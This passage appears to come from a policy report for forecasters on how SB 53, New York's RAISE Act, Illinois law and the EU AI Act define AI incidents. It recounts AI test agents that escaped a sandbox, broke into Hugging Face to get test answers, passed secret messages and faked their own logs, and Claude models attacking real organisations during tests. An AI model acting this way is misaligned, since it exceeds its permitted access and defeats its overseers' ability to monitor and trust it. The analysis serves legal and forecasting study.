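Given these limits, a question writer could ask, "Will the first annual summary by Cal OES under section 22757.13(g) report at least one critical safety incident?" The criteria might read as follows.

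- The question resolves as yes if the summary gives a total above zero, gives a range that excludes zero, or describes at least one event as a critical safety incident. Incidents reported by members of the public count.
- It resolves as no if the summary states that there were none.
- The resolver annuls it if the summary does neither, or if no copy is publicly available by July 1, 2027.

A resolver could settle this in a few minutes. The forecast would mainly concern what companies filed and what Cal OES chose to disclose, and the question's title should make that clear. A reader who saw only "20% chance of a critical AI safety incident" would misunderstand what was being forecast.

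The same summary could not settle "Will loss of control of a frontier model cause a death during 2027?", although the question seems to follow one of the law's categories. That category combines deaths with bodily injuries, and Cal OES may not publish figures by category at all. An incident reported in 2027 might have happened in 2026, and a count of zero would not establish that nobody died. The question needs a source that investigates individual deaths, such as a coroner or an accident investigator. The question writer could take at most the phrase "loss of control" from SB 53 and would have to define it.

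Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must also send the legislature and the governor a report with anonymized, aggregated information about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. SB 53 does not separately require publication of this report or the Cal OES summary. Whistleblower reports can concern dangers that have caused no harm, and they rely on the Labor Code's broader definitions. Adding them to the Cal OES total could count the same event twice and would include many reports that do not describe an incident.

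### Implementation and proposed changes

Cal OES had its reporting portal running before the first summary was due, but much of how it will handle reports is still unsettled. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published on November 10, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list triage of AI incident information, or deciding which reports need attention first, among the design choices California must make early in implementation. This matters to forecasters because triage could affect which public submissions Cal OES reviews, and so which events can enter the summary. Ziosi and colleagues also argue that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES.

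Pressure to widen the definition grew during the summer of 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI requested changes to a law it had opposed. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend improvements by November 16. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites both apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order sought ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". If legislators removed the injury requirement from the loss-of-control category, an agent's escape from a test environment could become reportable even if it harmed nobody.

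Newsom released the resulting recommendations on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes broader incident reporting, state safety standards and independent testing. It also proposes powers to limit AI systems that design their own successors and to order an emergency shutdown. These are recommendations, so the definitions in SB 53 stay as they are until legislators change them, which could happen soon. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation and that he wants it passed before he leaves office.

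An amendment would complicate any question that refers to "a critical safety incident under SB 53" without specifying a version of the law. If a wider definition took effect in mid-2027, the next summary could mix incidents reported under the old and new rules, and the total might jump because more events had become reportable. A question writer can keep the definition constant by citing the text in force on the day the question opens. That works if a resolver judges an event directly, but Cal OES will count incidents under the current law. A question based on the Cal OES total therefore has to follow the amendments or provide for annulment if the definition changes.

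The proposed shutdown power might eventually offer a better resolution source. According to Saxena, the state could use it against an immediately dangerous AI system that its developer cannot or will not control. An order against a widely used model would be hard to keep secret because customers would lose access, but one against a model used only inside a company could remain as private as an incident report unless the law requires the state to publish it.

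## Two incidents of 2026 tested against the definitions

Two events in SB 53's first year in force are good test cases for its definitions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers without being told to. In October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking an AI tool that the exchange used internally. A state official said the July intrusion fell short of the reporting threshold. The October theft probably falls outside the definition too, even though the losses were more than six times the law's $1 billion figure.

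### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion into part of the company's production systems that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know which AI model powered the agent.

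OpenAI (2026) reported on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had switched off some of their usual safeguards so that the test would measure their full ability. The models escaped an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

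OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report give most of the dates a resolver needs.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to similar activity during a hacking test and let the test continue |
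| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates a new alert, connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its models' role |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

According to Pho's article for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The known harm was modest by comparison. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and no injuries were reported.

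### Three categories that require harm

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare the intrusion with SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident. They note that New York and Illinois define the term identically, so the analysis also applies to those laws. They conclude that three categories don't apply, because each requires actual harm of a kind that did not occur.

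The agents downloaded private code from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Even if they had reached a frontier model's weights there, the incident would not fit the category for model weights, because no injury resulted.

The category for a catastrophic risk that materialises comes closer to fitting the incident. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53 lists both kinds of conduct. But nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. OpenAI did report significant costs and delays to its research, but a research delay is not clearly a loss of property, and the losses seem very unlikely to reach $1 billion.

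The remaining harm-based category is loss of control. Most people would probably use that phrase for what happened, but OpenAI has been careful with it. Its August account calls the intrusion a "warning shot" and refers to the possibility of loss-of-control incidents. At a legislative hearing on August 10, John Lindsay of OpenAI said the phrase had both technical and legal meanings, and he declined to classify the intrusion until the company finished its investigation. The label doesn't matter under SB 53, because this category also requires death or bodily injury, but it would have decided how a forecasting question resolved if the question used "loss of control" without defining it.

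### The deception category

An incident can fall under the deception category even if no one is injured, but it must involve deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and involve materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion might meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets all of them.

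They wrote in July that the evidence could support either view on whether the agents had been deceptive. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive, but they might have been using every available means to solve a task without hiding anything. The public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions.

Evidence of concealment emerged in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission and, Mission Local reports, found that they had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are much stronger evidence of deception than the escape, because people rely on logs to learn what a system did. The messages are weaker evidence, since an OpenAI team had noticed some of that activity in May. A company's lawyer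 could still argue that the agents falsified records to pass the test, not to defeat OpenAI's monitoring. SB 53 requires that aim, so a resolver would again have to infer the agents' purpose.

Sources disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. On that reading, an agent that misbehaves during a hacking test is doing roughly what the test was meant to elicit. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, because the test was meant to elicit hacking in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, OpenAI had not designed it to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

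The narrower reading fits the text better because "this behavior" refers back to deceptive techniques, and a test of hacking ability does not test whether a model will falsify its logs. KQED's reading would also exempt almost anything a model did during any safety test, which would give companies an odd incentive. According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents began leaving messages for each other in May, during training runs, which are not evaluations. If that conduct was deceptive, the exception would not cover it on either reading.

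Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes a disaster more likely in a loose sense, but so do most improvements in AI models, and an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of 50 casualties. One could argue the opposite by citing OpenAI's own account, which describes the intrusion as evidence that highly capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". SB 53 also doesn't specify a baseline for "increased". If a company had already published an assessment warning that its model could hack autonomously, an intrusion might confirm the existing risk estimate without raising it. A company that had given no such warning would find it harder to deny an increase.

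The intrusion was a critical safety incident only if all the conditions hold, so a forecaster should be less confident in that classification than in any single condition. In a hypothetical case, a resolver might see an 80% chance that the conduct was deceptive, an 80% chance that the evaluation exception does not apply, and a 40% chance that the risk condition holds. If these judgments are independent, the chance that the intrusion was a critical safety incident is only about 26%.

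Even the reporting deadline would have been open to dispute. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on July 20, so the 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4. But if the message board was itself a reportable deception, the discovery could date from June 27, and the deadline would have fallen on July 12, in the middle of the intrusion.

### What the state said about the threshold

The state gave its view at the August 10 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, whether any reports had arrived through the SB 53 portal. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for the SB 53 requirement. He had already told the committee that the public knew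 about the recent incidents because the companies had voluntarily disclosed them.

Snow's words are less definite than the news reports that treated them as a ruling on the intrusion. He was referring to a threshold Bauer-Kahan had mentioned earlier, but she had mentioned two kinds. The first kind determines which companies the law covers, and she said no company had met those thresholds when the bill passed. The second is the harm threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. She then listed both kinds together, and Snow answered only that his office was continuing to evaluate the thresholds. He most likely meant the harm threshold, since LawAI had identified OpenAI as a frontier developer months before. Neither of them mentioned the deception category in that exchange, although it has no casualty or damage threshold and was the only category that could plausibly apply.

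Snow also spoke 16 days before METR's findings came out. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is surely true, but it does not address the faked logs. Boone reports that the state attorney general has since alleged in a public-nuisance lawsuit that OpenAI's models try to deceive monitors, but this allegation is not a finding under SB 53.

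A question such as "Will Cal OES announce by December 1, 2026 that the Hugging Face intrusion was a critical safety incident?" would therefore resolve as no on the public record. "Will Cal OES find that the intrusion was not a critical safety incident?" would be much more contentious, because forecasters could dispute whether an oral answer at a hearing counts as a finding. The second question would need to specify that only a written determination counts.

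Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. He is probably right about the bill's reporting duty, which could cover models acting on their own. But the intrusion would not have met the bill's definition of critical harm, which required far more damage. Someone who used that definition for a forecasting question in 2024 would have had to answer no in July 2026, as they would have with SB 53's definition.

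### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California in a LinkedIn post to extend SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said smaller competitors might find such measures harder to afford.

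A monitoring duty would make a company more likely to notice the next intrusion early. It would not by itself make the intrusion reportable, because the definition of a critical safety incident could stay the same. Arnold and Llerena propose changing the reporting rule so that companies would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was harmed. Companies would also have to report unexpected events that reveal advanced hacking or biological capabilities, or failures of safety and security. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify. Forecasters would then have a more informative count of incidents, but that count would be an even worse proxy for catastrophe.

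### The theft from Binance

Hackers stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance in 2026. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) dates the theft to October 29, and Deutscher's *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (2026) ranks it as the largest of its kind. The hackers had spent months working their way into the company. Binance said they used fake recruitment and misused the exchange's own AI tool, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that they used a tampered download for software developers, and that the internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets.

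People evidently planned and directed the theft. The day after the attack, IBTimes UK's *'User Funds Are Safe!'* (2026) reported that researchers had linked it to North Korean hackers. The FBI later blamed North Korea too, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

Stolen cryptocurrency is lost property, and the $6.34 billion taken is far above the $1 billion threshold in SB 53's definition. But Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by October 31. If a resolver counted only the remaining 2%, the loss would be about $127 million, below the threshold. That seems the wrong way to count, because a company that refills customers' accounts from its own funds has taken over their loss, and the thieves still have the money. The argument for a smaller figure would be better if investigators recovered the stolen tokens. A question writer can avoid the dispute by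 measuring the property's value at the time of the theft, before any recovery, insurance or compensation.

The rest of the definition is harder to satisfy. The incident must involve a frontier model, and an "internal AI tool" might run on a frontier model rented from its developer or on a much smaller one, so a resolver would need to know which model it was and how much computing power was used to train it.

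A theft or cyberattack counts only if the model also acted with no meaningful human oversight, and the most natural answer here is that the hackers were overseeing it. The law doesn't specify whose oversight matters, so someone could argue that it means oversight by a person entitled to use the tool, and that Binance's staff had lost that oversight. LawAI's reading, that the list leaves out attacks a human directed, is simpler and doesn't require a resolver to add words to the law.

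The provision for models that evade the control of their developer or user probably does not apply, unless the tool began to act against the wishes of both Binance and the hackers. Binance, the user, did lose control of the tool. But a car thief also deprives the owner of control, and few people would say the car had evaded its owner. "Evade" suggests something the model does, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test environment.

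The next test is whether the AI tool contributed materially to the attack. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacked tool was the only new element in the attack, and that the other steps needed no AI. However, material contribution doesn't depend on how much of the attack was new. The tool contributed materially if it gave the hackers access to wallet engineers that they could not have got otherwise, but it mostly saved them time if they could have reached the same devices through the tampered download a week later. Settling this would take a forensic reconstruction of the attack, and even then reasonable investigators could disagree about what the hackers would have done without the tool.

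Probably no frontier developer had to report the theft. Binance is an exchange and presumably not a frontier developer. If the tool ran on another company's frontier model, that company would have had to report the theft only if it was a critical safety incident involving its model, which it probably was not. The developer also might not have been able to know that its model was involved until Binance published its findings. Binance or a member of the public could still choose to report the theft through the state's portal.

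### Three questions and their answers

OpenAI's agents chose their target and carried out an attack on their own, with little measurable damage. The hackers who robbed Binance caused enormous damage, but people directed the AI, and its part in the theft is disputed. Small differences in a question's wording can therefore make it resolve as yes for one incident and no for the other.

| Question about 2026 | Hugging Face | Binance |
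|---|---|---|
| Will an AI agent break into another organisation's computers without a human directing the attack? | Yes | No |
| Will a cyberattack that makes use of an AI system cause losses of more than $1 billion? | No | Yes, if the loss is the value at the time of the theft |
| Will a frontier model materially contribute to over $1 billion in property damage or loss in a single incident, by attacking or stealing with no meaningful human oversight or by evading its developer's or user's control? | No | Probably no |

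The question about an autonomous agent is unusually easy to answer for Hugging Face, because both companies agree on what happened and Snow told legislators that no human had directed the intrusion. But OpenAI had instructed its models to hack as part of the test, so the criteria should state that nobody directed an attack on that particular organisation. Three recent cases at Anthropic show why this detail is needed. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, testified at the August hearing that its Claude models had broken into real organisations during tests. An error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the victims had names very similar to the made-up targets in the instructions. A forecaster could say either that the AI attacked these organisations on its own or that it followed its instructions but attacked the wrong target.

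The answer to the question about losses depends on the AI's role, which the public learned about several days after the theft. On October 30, a resolver would have known about the missing billions but had little reason to think AI was involved. If the question had covered only events up to October 31, it should still have resolved as yes once Binance published its findings in November, provided that the criteria allowed later evidence about earlier events. "Makes use of an AI system" is also very easy to satisfy. As AI tools become standard in offices, almost any large theft will involve one, and the question will gradually become one about large cyberattacks in general. Requiring a published investigation to identify a step that depended on the AI would keep the question focused on AI, but resolution would take longer.

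The question based on SB 53 resolves as no for Hugging Face because of the damage threshold. For Binance, the answer depends on the oversight condition and on facts about the tool that might never become public. If those facts remained unknown, some resolvers would answer no because nobody had shown that the conditions were met, and others would annul the question. Question writers need to specify which of these outcomes applies. Without the conditions about oversight and control, the theft could count, but only if the tool used a frontier model that contributed materially to the theft.

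## New York's RAISE Act: a definition rewritten after the bill passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with its own definition of an AI catastrophe. Nine months later, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second bill that replaced the whole text, mostly with California's wording. The act kept its name and its place in the state code, so a forecasting question that cites "the RAISE Act" could refer to either version.

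### The definitions in the first version

As passed in 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) took the term "critical harm" from SB 1047 but specified a minimum number of casualties. It defined a critical harm as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property". A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

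The harm also had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model that acted "with no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. As in SB 1047, the crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so a resolver would again have to decide whether software had a state of mind. But the bill left out the vaguest part of SB 1047, a catch-all category for "other grave harms".

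Harm caused by "an intervening human actor", such as a terrorist who uses a model's advice, counted only if the developer's activities were "a substantial factor" in it and the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities. It also had to be reasonably possible to prevent or mitigate that conduct through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

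This rule would be very hard to apply to a weapons attack. If a chatbot with 500 million users gave one of them a working method for making nerve gas, and 150 people died, the model would clearly have enabled the deaths. But lawyers could dispute whether the attack was a probable consequence of releasing the chatbot, with one side arguing that almost none of its users are terrorists and the other that, among 500 million, somebody was bound to try. The resolver would also have to judge whether a better filter would have stopped the attack, probably without seeing the company's test results. The rule is about whether the developer is responsible, so a question about whether AI contributed to mass deaths should leave it out.

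The bill's reporting duty used a broader term, "safety incident". This meant a known critical harm, or one of four other kinds of event if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- the theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
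- unauthorised use of a model.

None of the four required an injury or deception. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face fits at least two of them fairly well, since OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and attacked a company without being told to. OpenAI could have disputed whether the intrusion showed an increased risk, but the lack of injuries, which ruled it out of most of SB 53's categories, would not have ruled it out here.

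The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the RAISE Act would require companies to report safety incidents to the public, but the bill's text required them to report to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. A question writer who relied on that summary would have expected public reports that the bill did not require.

### How a chapter amendment works

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can sign it in exchange for the legislature's promise to change it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) says that the agreement is apparently only a handshake deal and that the original bill is the law until the governor signs the amendment. The group, which campaigns on New York state government, knew of no chapter amendment that had been stopped or vetoed.

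Hochul objected that the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53 and that legislators won back a few stronger provisions. Which text "the RAISE Act" refers to therefore depends on the date.

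| Date | Event | Status of "critical harm" |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The legislature passes the bill (S6953-B) | In a bill that is not yet law |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs it | In a law that has not taken effect |
| January 2026 | Legislators introduce the amendment (S8828 and A9449) | Unchanged, but the public can read its replacement |
| March 19, 2026 | The first version takes effect | In force |
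| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the amendment | Replaced by California's terms, with a start date of January 1, 2027 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* gives the date of March 19, which follows from the bill's rule that the act would take effect 90 days after becoming law. The definition of "critical harm" was therefore apparently in force in New York for eight days. As of early December 2026, developers do not yet have duties under either version.

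Press coverage sometimes used terms that the law did not yet contain. Four days after Hochul signed the first version, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quoted a description of developers' duty to report "critical safety incidents", a term that was not in the text she had signed.

### What the amendment changed

The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the entire article and adopted SB 53's definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that New York and California now define catastrophic risk the same way.

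| | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Main term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial threshold | At least $1 billion in "damages to rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" |
| Must the harm come from a single incident? | No | Yes |
| Conduct by a model acting alone | Any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
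| Is evading human control enough? | No | Yes, if it leads to harm of the required size |
| Incidents reportable without an injury or large loss | Four kinds | Deception of the developer |

The amended version has a lower casualty threshold, but it is not broader overall. It excludes smaller harms that add up to a large total, and it excludes deaths from gross negligence unless the model evaded control. It also excludes falls in share prices, which the first version did not mention.

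The amendment also changed which models count. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as smaller models trained using those models or their output ("knowledge distillation") at a computing cost above $5 million. The amended version drops both cost conditions and the distillation provision. If someone used a distilled model trained with 10^25 operations to start an epidemic, the epidemic could have counted under the first version but not under the second.

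### The new office and its annual report

Developers must report critical safety incidents to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. They have 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline helps the state more than it helps forecasters, because incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law.

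From January 1, 2028, the office must produce an annual report on incidents, anonymized and aggregated like California's. The sponsor's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate), describes this as a duty to publish, but the law only requires the office to send the report to the governor and eight legislators. Those eight include the minority leaders of both chambers, so the report will probably become public, but a question writer should not assume so.

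Two other features could make New York more useful to resolvers than California. The office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, giving outsiders an official record of some of the companies the law covers. It can also make rules and may consider new publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident, so it could make more information public without a new statute. Because the office could also change how companies report, anyone writing a question based on its figures has to allow for changes in regulations as well as in the law.

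### Illinois and the common wording

Illinois adopted the same two definitions in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws focuses on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which all three cover. The laws also use the same computing threshold for frontier models and the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, but their reporting systems differ.

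| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| First annual summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Are incident reports exempt from public records requests? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

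The shared wording makes it easier to write a question that accepts an official finding from any of the three states. But adding up the states' annual totals could count the same incident more than once, because a company may have to report it to all three. California and Illinois also encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, so their totals could include events that New York's leaves out.

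The same words can also have different effects in California and New York, because each state has its own criminal law. An attempt that injures nobody can be an assault in California, but assault in New York generally requires an injury. This difference should rarely matter once more than 50 people have been hurt.

Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Each developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the developer's safety framework and related publications, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section of the law. An auditor might therefore find that a developer's process for identifying incidents was poor without establishing that an incident had occurred.

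### A question written in mid-2025

A forecaster in July 2025 might reasonably have asked, "Will a critical harm, as defined in the RAISE Act, occur before January 1, 2030?", because the definition had numerical thresholds and the legislature had just approved it. After the amendment, a resolver could read the question in several ways.

- The resolver could apply the 2025 definition, because that is what forecasters read.
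- The resolver could look for the term in the current act, fail to find it and annul the question. Someone stricter might answer no, on the grounds that nothing can meet a definition that no longer exists.
- The resolver could treat "catastrophic risk" as the replacement and ask whether harm of that kind and size had occurred.
- The resolver could choose "critical safety incident" because it refers to an event and not a risk. A single injury might then be enough.

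The choice between the 2025 definition and "catastrophic risk" could change the answer in either direction, as these invented events show.

| Event in 2028 | 2025 definition | Harm under "catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model acting alone attacks a hospital network, and 70 patients die that night | No, unless losses reach $1 billion | Yes |
| A frontier model running a chemical plant disables an alarm, and 150 workers die | Yes, if this amounts to gross negligence | No, unless the model evaded control |
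| A group makes nerve gas with a frontier model's expert help and kills 30 people in each of five attacks over a year | Yes, if the rule on intervening people is satisfied | Probably no, because no single attack is large enough |

Forecasters would also have to predict the resolver's choice. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a qualifying event at 3% under the 2025 definition and 5% under the replacement. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the resolver will use the 2025 definition, a 30% chance of the replacement and a 20% chance of annulment. Annulled questions are not scored, so her best forecast is (0.5 × 3% + 0.3 × 5%) / 0.8, or 3.75%, which is not her probability of an event under either definition. If the resolver then announced that the 2025 definition applied, she would lower her forecast to 3%, even though her estimates of the risk had not changed.

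The 2025 text is the fairest choice, because forecasters accepted the question on those terms. It is also still available, since a chapter amendment has its own bill number and does not change the original bill's page. But a resolver who looks in the state code will find only the new definitions, which appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). Subdivision 7, which used to define critical harm, now defines a "frontier AI framework", so citing the exact section and subdivision would have made the question more confusing.

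Unofficial copies of the Act can mix its old and new versions. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026) has the new definitions, but the same site's contents page, Public.Law's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act*, lists the sections of the first version. A resolver who combined the two would be relying on a text that was never law.

### Federal preemption as of December 2026

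State legislators can change these laws, and Congress can preempt them. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued on December 11, 2025, tries to discourage state AI laws by threatening to withhold federal funding. It also directs federal agencies to challenge laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

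An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can lead a state to change one. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. It did not stop the laws in California, New York or Illinois. Amendments made under federal pressure create the same problem for forecasters as a chapter amendment, because the law's contents change while its name stays the same.

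Congress has not displaced the three laws either. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025, and the White House later called again for preemption, including preemption of laws that regulate "AI development". In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have written much of the three states' approach into federal law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules for frontier models closely tracked the state laws, but described the draft's prospects as uncertain, partly because preemption was such a sensitive issue.

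Three newer proposals were pending in early December. None would override stronger state laws, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

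People could disagree about which state laws are "stronger" and therefore protected. New York's deadline, for example, is shorter than California's, but its definition of an incident is no broader. If a federal law had a longer deadline than New York's but a broader definition, a court might have to decide which law was stronger, and on which points.

None of the proposals is certain to pass. The Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026) links to the FRONTIER Act as House bill 9925 of the current Congress, which ends in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, and a reintroduced bill gets a new number and often new wording. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that members of the next Congress want heavier regulation, but that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

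Federal rules could also reduce the states' incident counts without preempting state law. New York and Illinois, like California, let developers follow a designated federal reporting rule that is at least equivalent to the state's. New York requires those developers to send its office copies of their federal reports, so its count should still include their incidents. Illinois has no such requirement, so its count could fall even if the number of incidents did not.

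### Clauses that protect a question from changes in the law

The simplest protection is to copy the definition into the question instead of citing the law. The writer can then correct its weaknesses as well. A version based on the 2025 text, without the rule on intervening people, might begin like this:

> "Critical harm" means that at least 100 people die or are seriously injured, or that property losses reach $1 billion, because of an event described below. The definition is adapted from New York bill S6953-B. If the two differ, this question's wording applies.

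A writer who prefers to cite the law should name a particular document and its date. "The law in force when this question opens" would have failed in July 2025, because the RAISE Act had passed but was not in force. This wording avoids the problem:

> "The RAISE Act" means bill S6953-B as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, whether or not it becomes or remains law. Later amendments, court rulings and federal laws do not change the definition.

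A fixed definition would not work for a question about the number of incidents in New York's annual report, which, like California's summary, will follow the law as it then stands. Such a question needs a rule for repeal, delay or a change of definition:

> The resolver annuls this question if New York's duty to report critical safety incidents is in force for less than nine months of 2027, or if the state changes the definition of such an incident before the end of that year.

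"For any reason" covers a repeal, a postponement, a court order and preemption. Without this clause, a question about whether the report will include an incident could resolve as no only because companies had stopped reporting. If a delay seems more likely than a repeal, the question writer could extend the deadline by the length of the delay, up to perhaps a year.

The report might also exist without being public, so the question should name a second source:

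> If no copy of New York's first annual report is public by July 1, 2028, the resolver uses any total that the office or a recipient of the report has stated publicly. If neither has stated a total, the resolver uses California's summary due in January 2028.

California's summary is a reasonable substitute because it should cover many of the same companies over nearly the same period, under the same definition. It would work better for a question about whether any incident occurred than for one about the exact number. A company that discovered an incident on December 28, 2027 would have to report it to New York by December 31 but could wait until January 12 to report it to California.

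California's summary would also stop working as a substitute if the state changed its definition first. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the governor's proposals to strengthen the state's rules, and New York and Illinois would not automatically adopt any new wording. The question writer can add that the summary counts only if California's definition still matches New York's. Preemption could remove both sources at once, so a question about deaths or damage should instead use a second source that doesn't depend on AI laws, such as a coroner.

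## The EU AI Act's serious incident as a basis for counting

A single death can be a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act, so the natural quantity to forecast is the number of incidents. The Act provides some basis for a count because it defines these incidents and requires companies to report them to national authorities, which must then inform the European Commission. But most of the reporting will start in December 2027 at the earliest, many of the deadliest incidents will be reported to other regulators, and nobody has to publish a total.

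### Four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it results directly or indirectly in at least one of these harms:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
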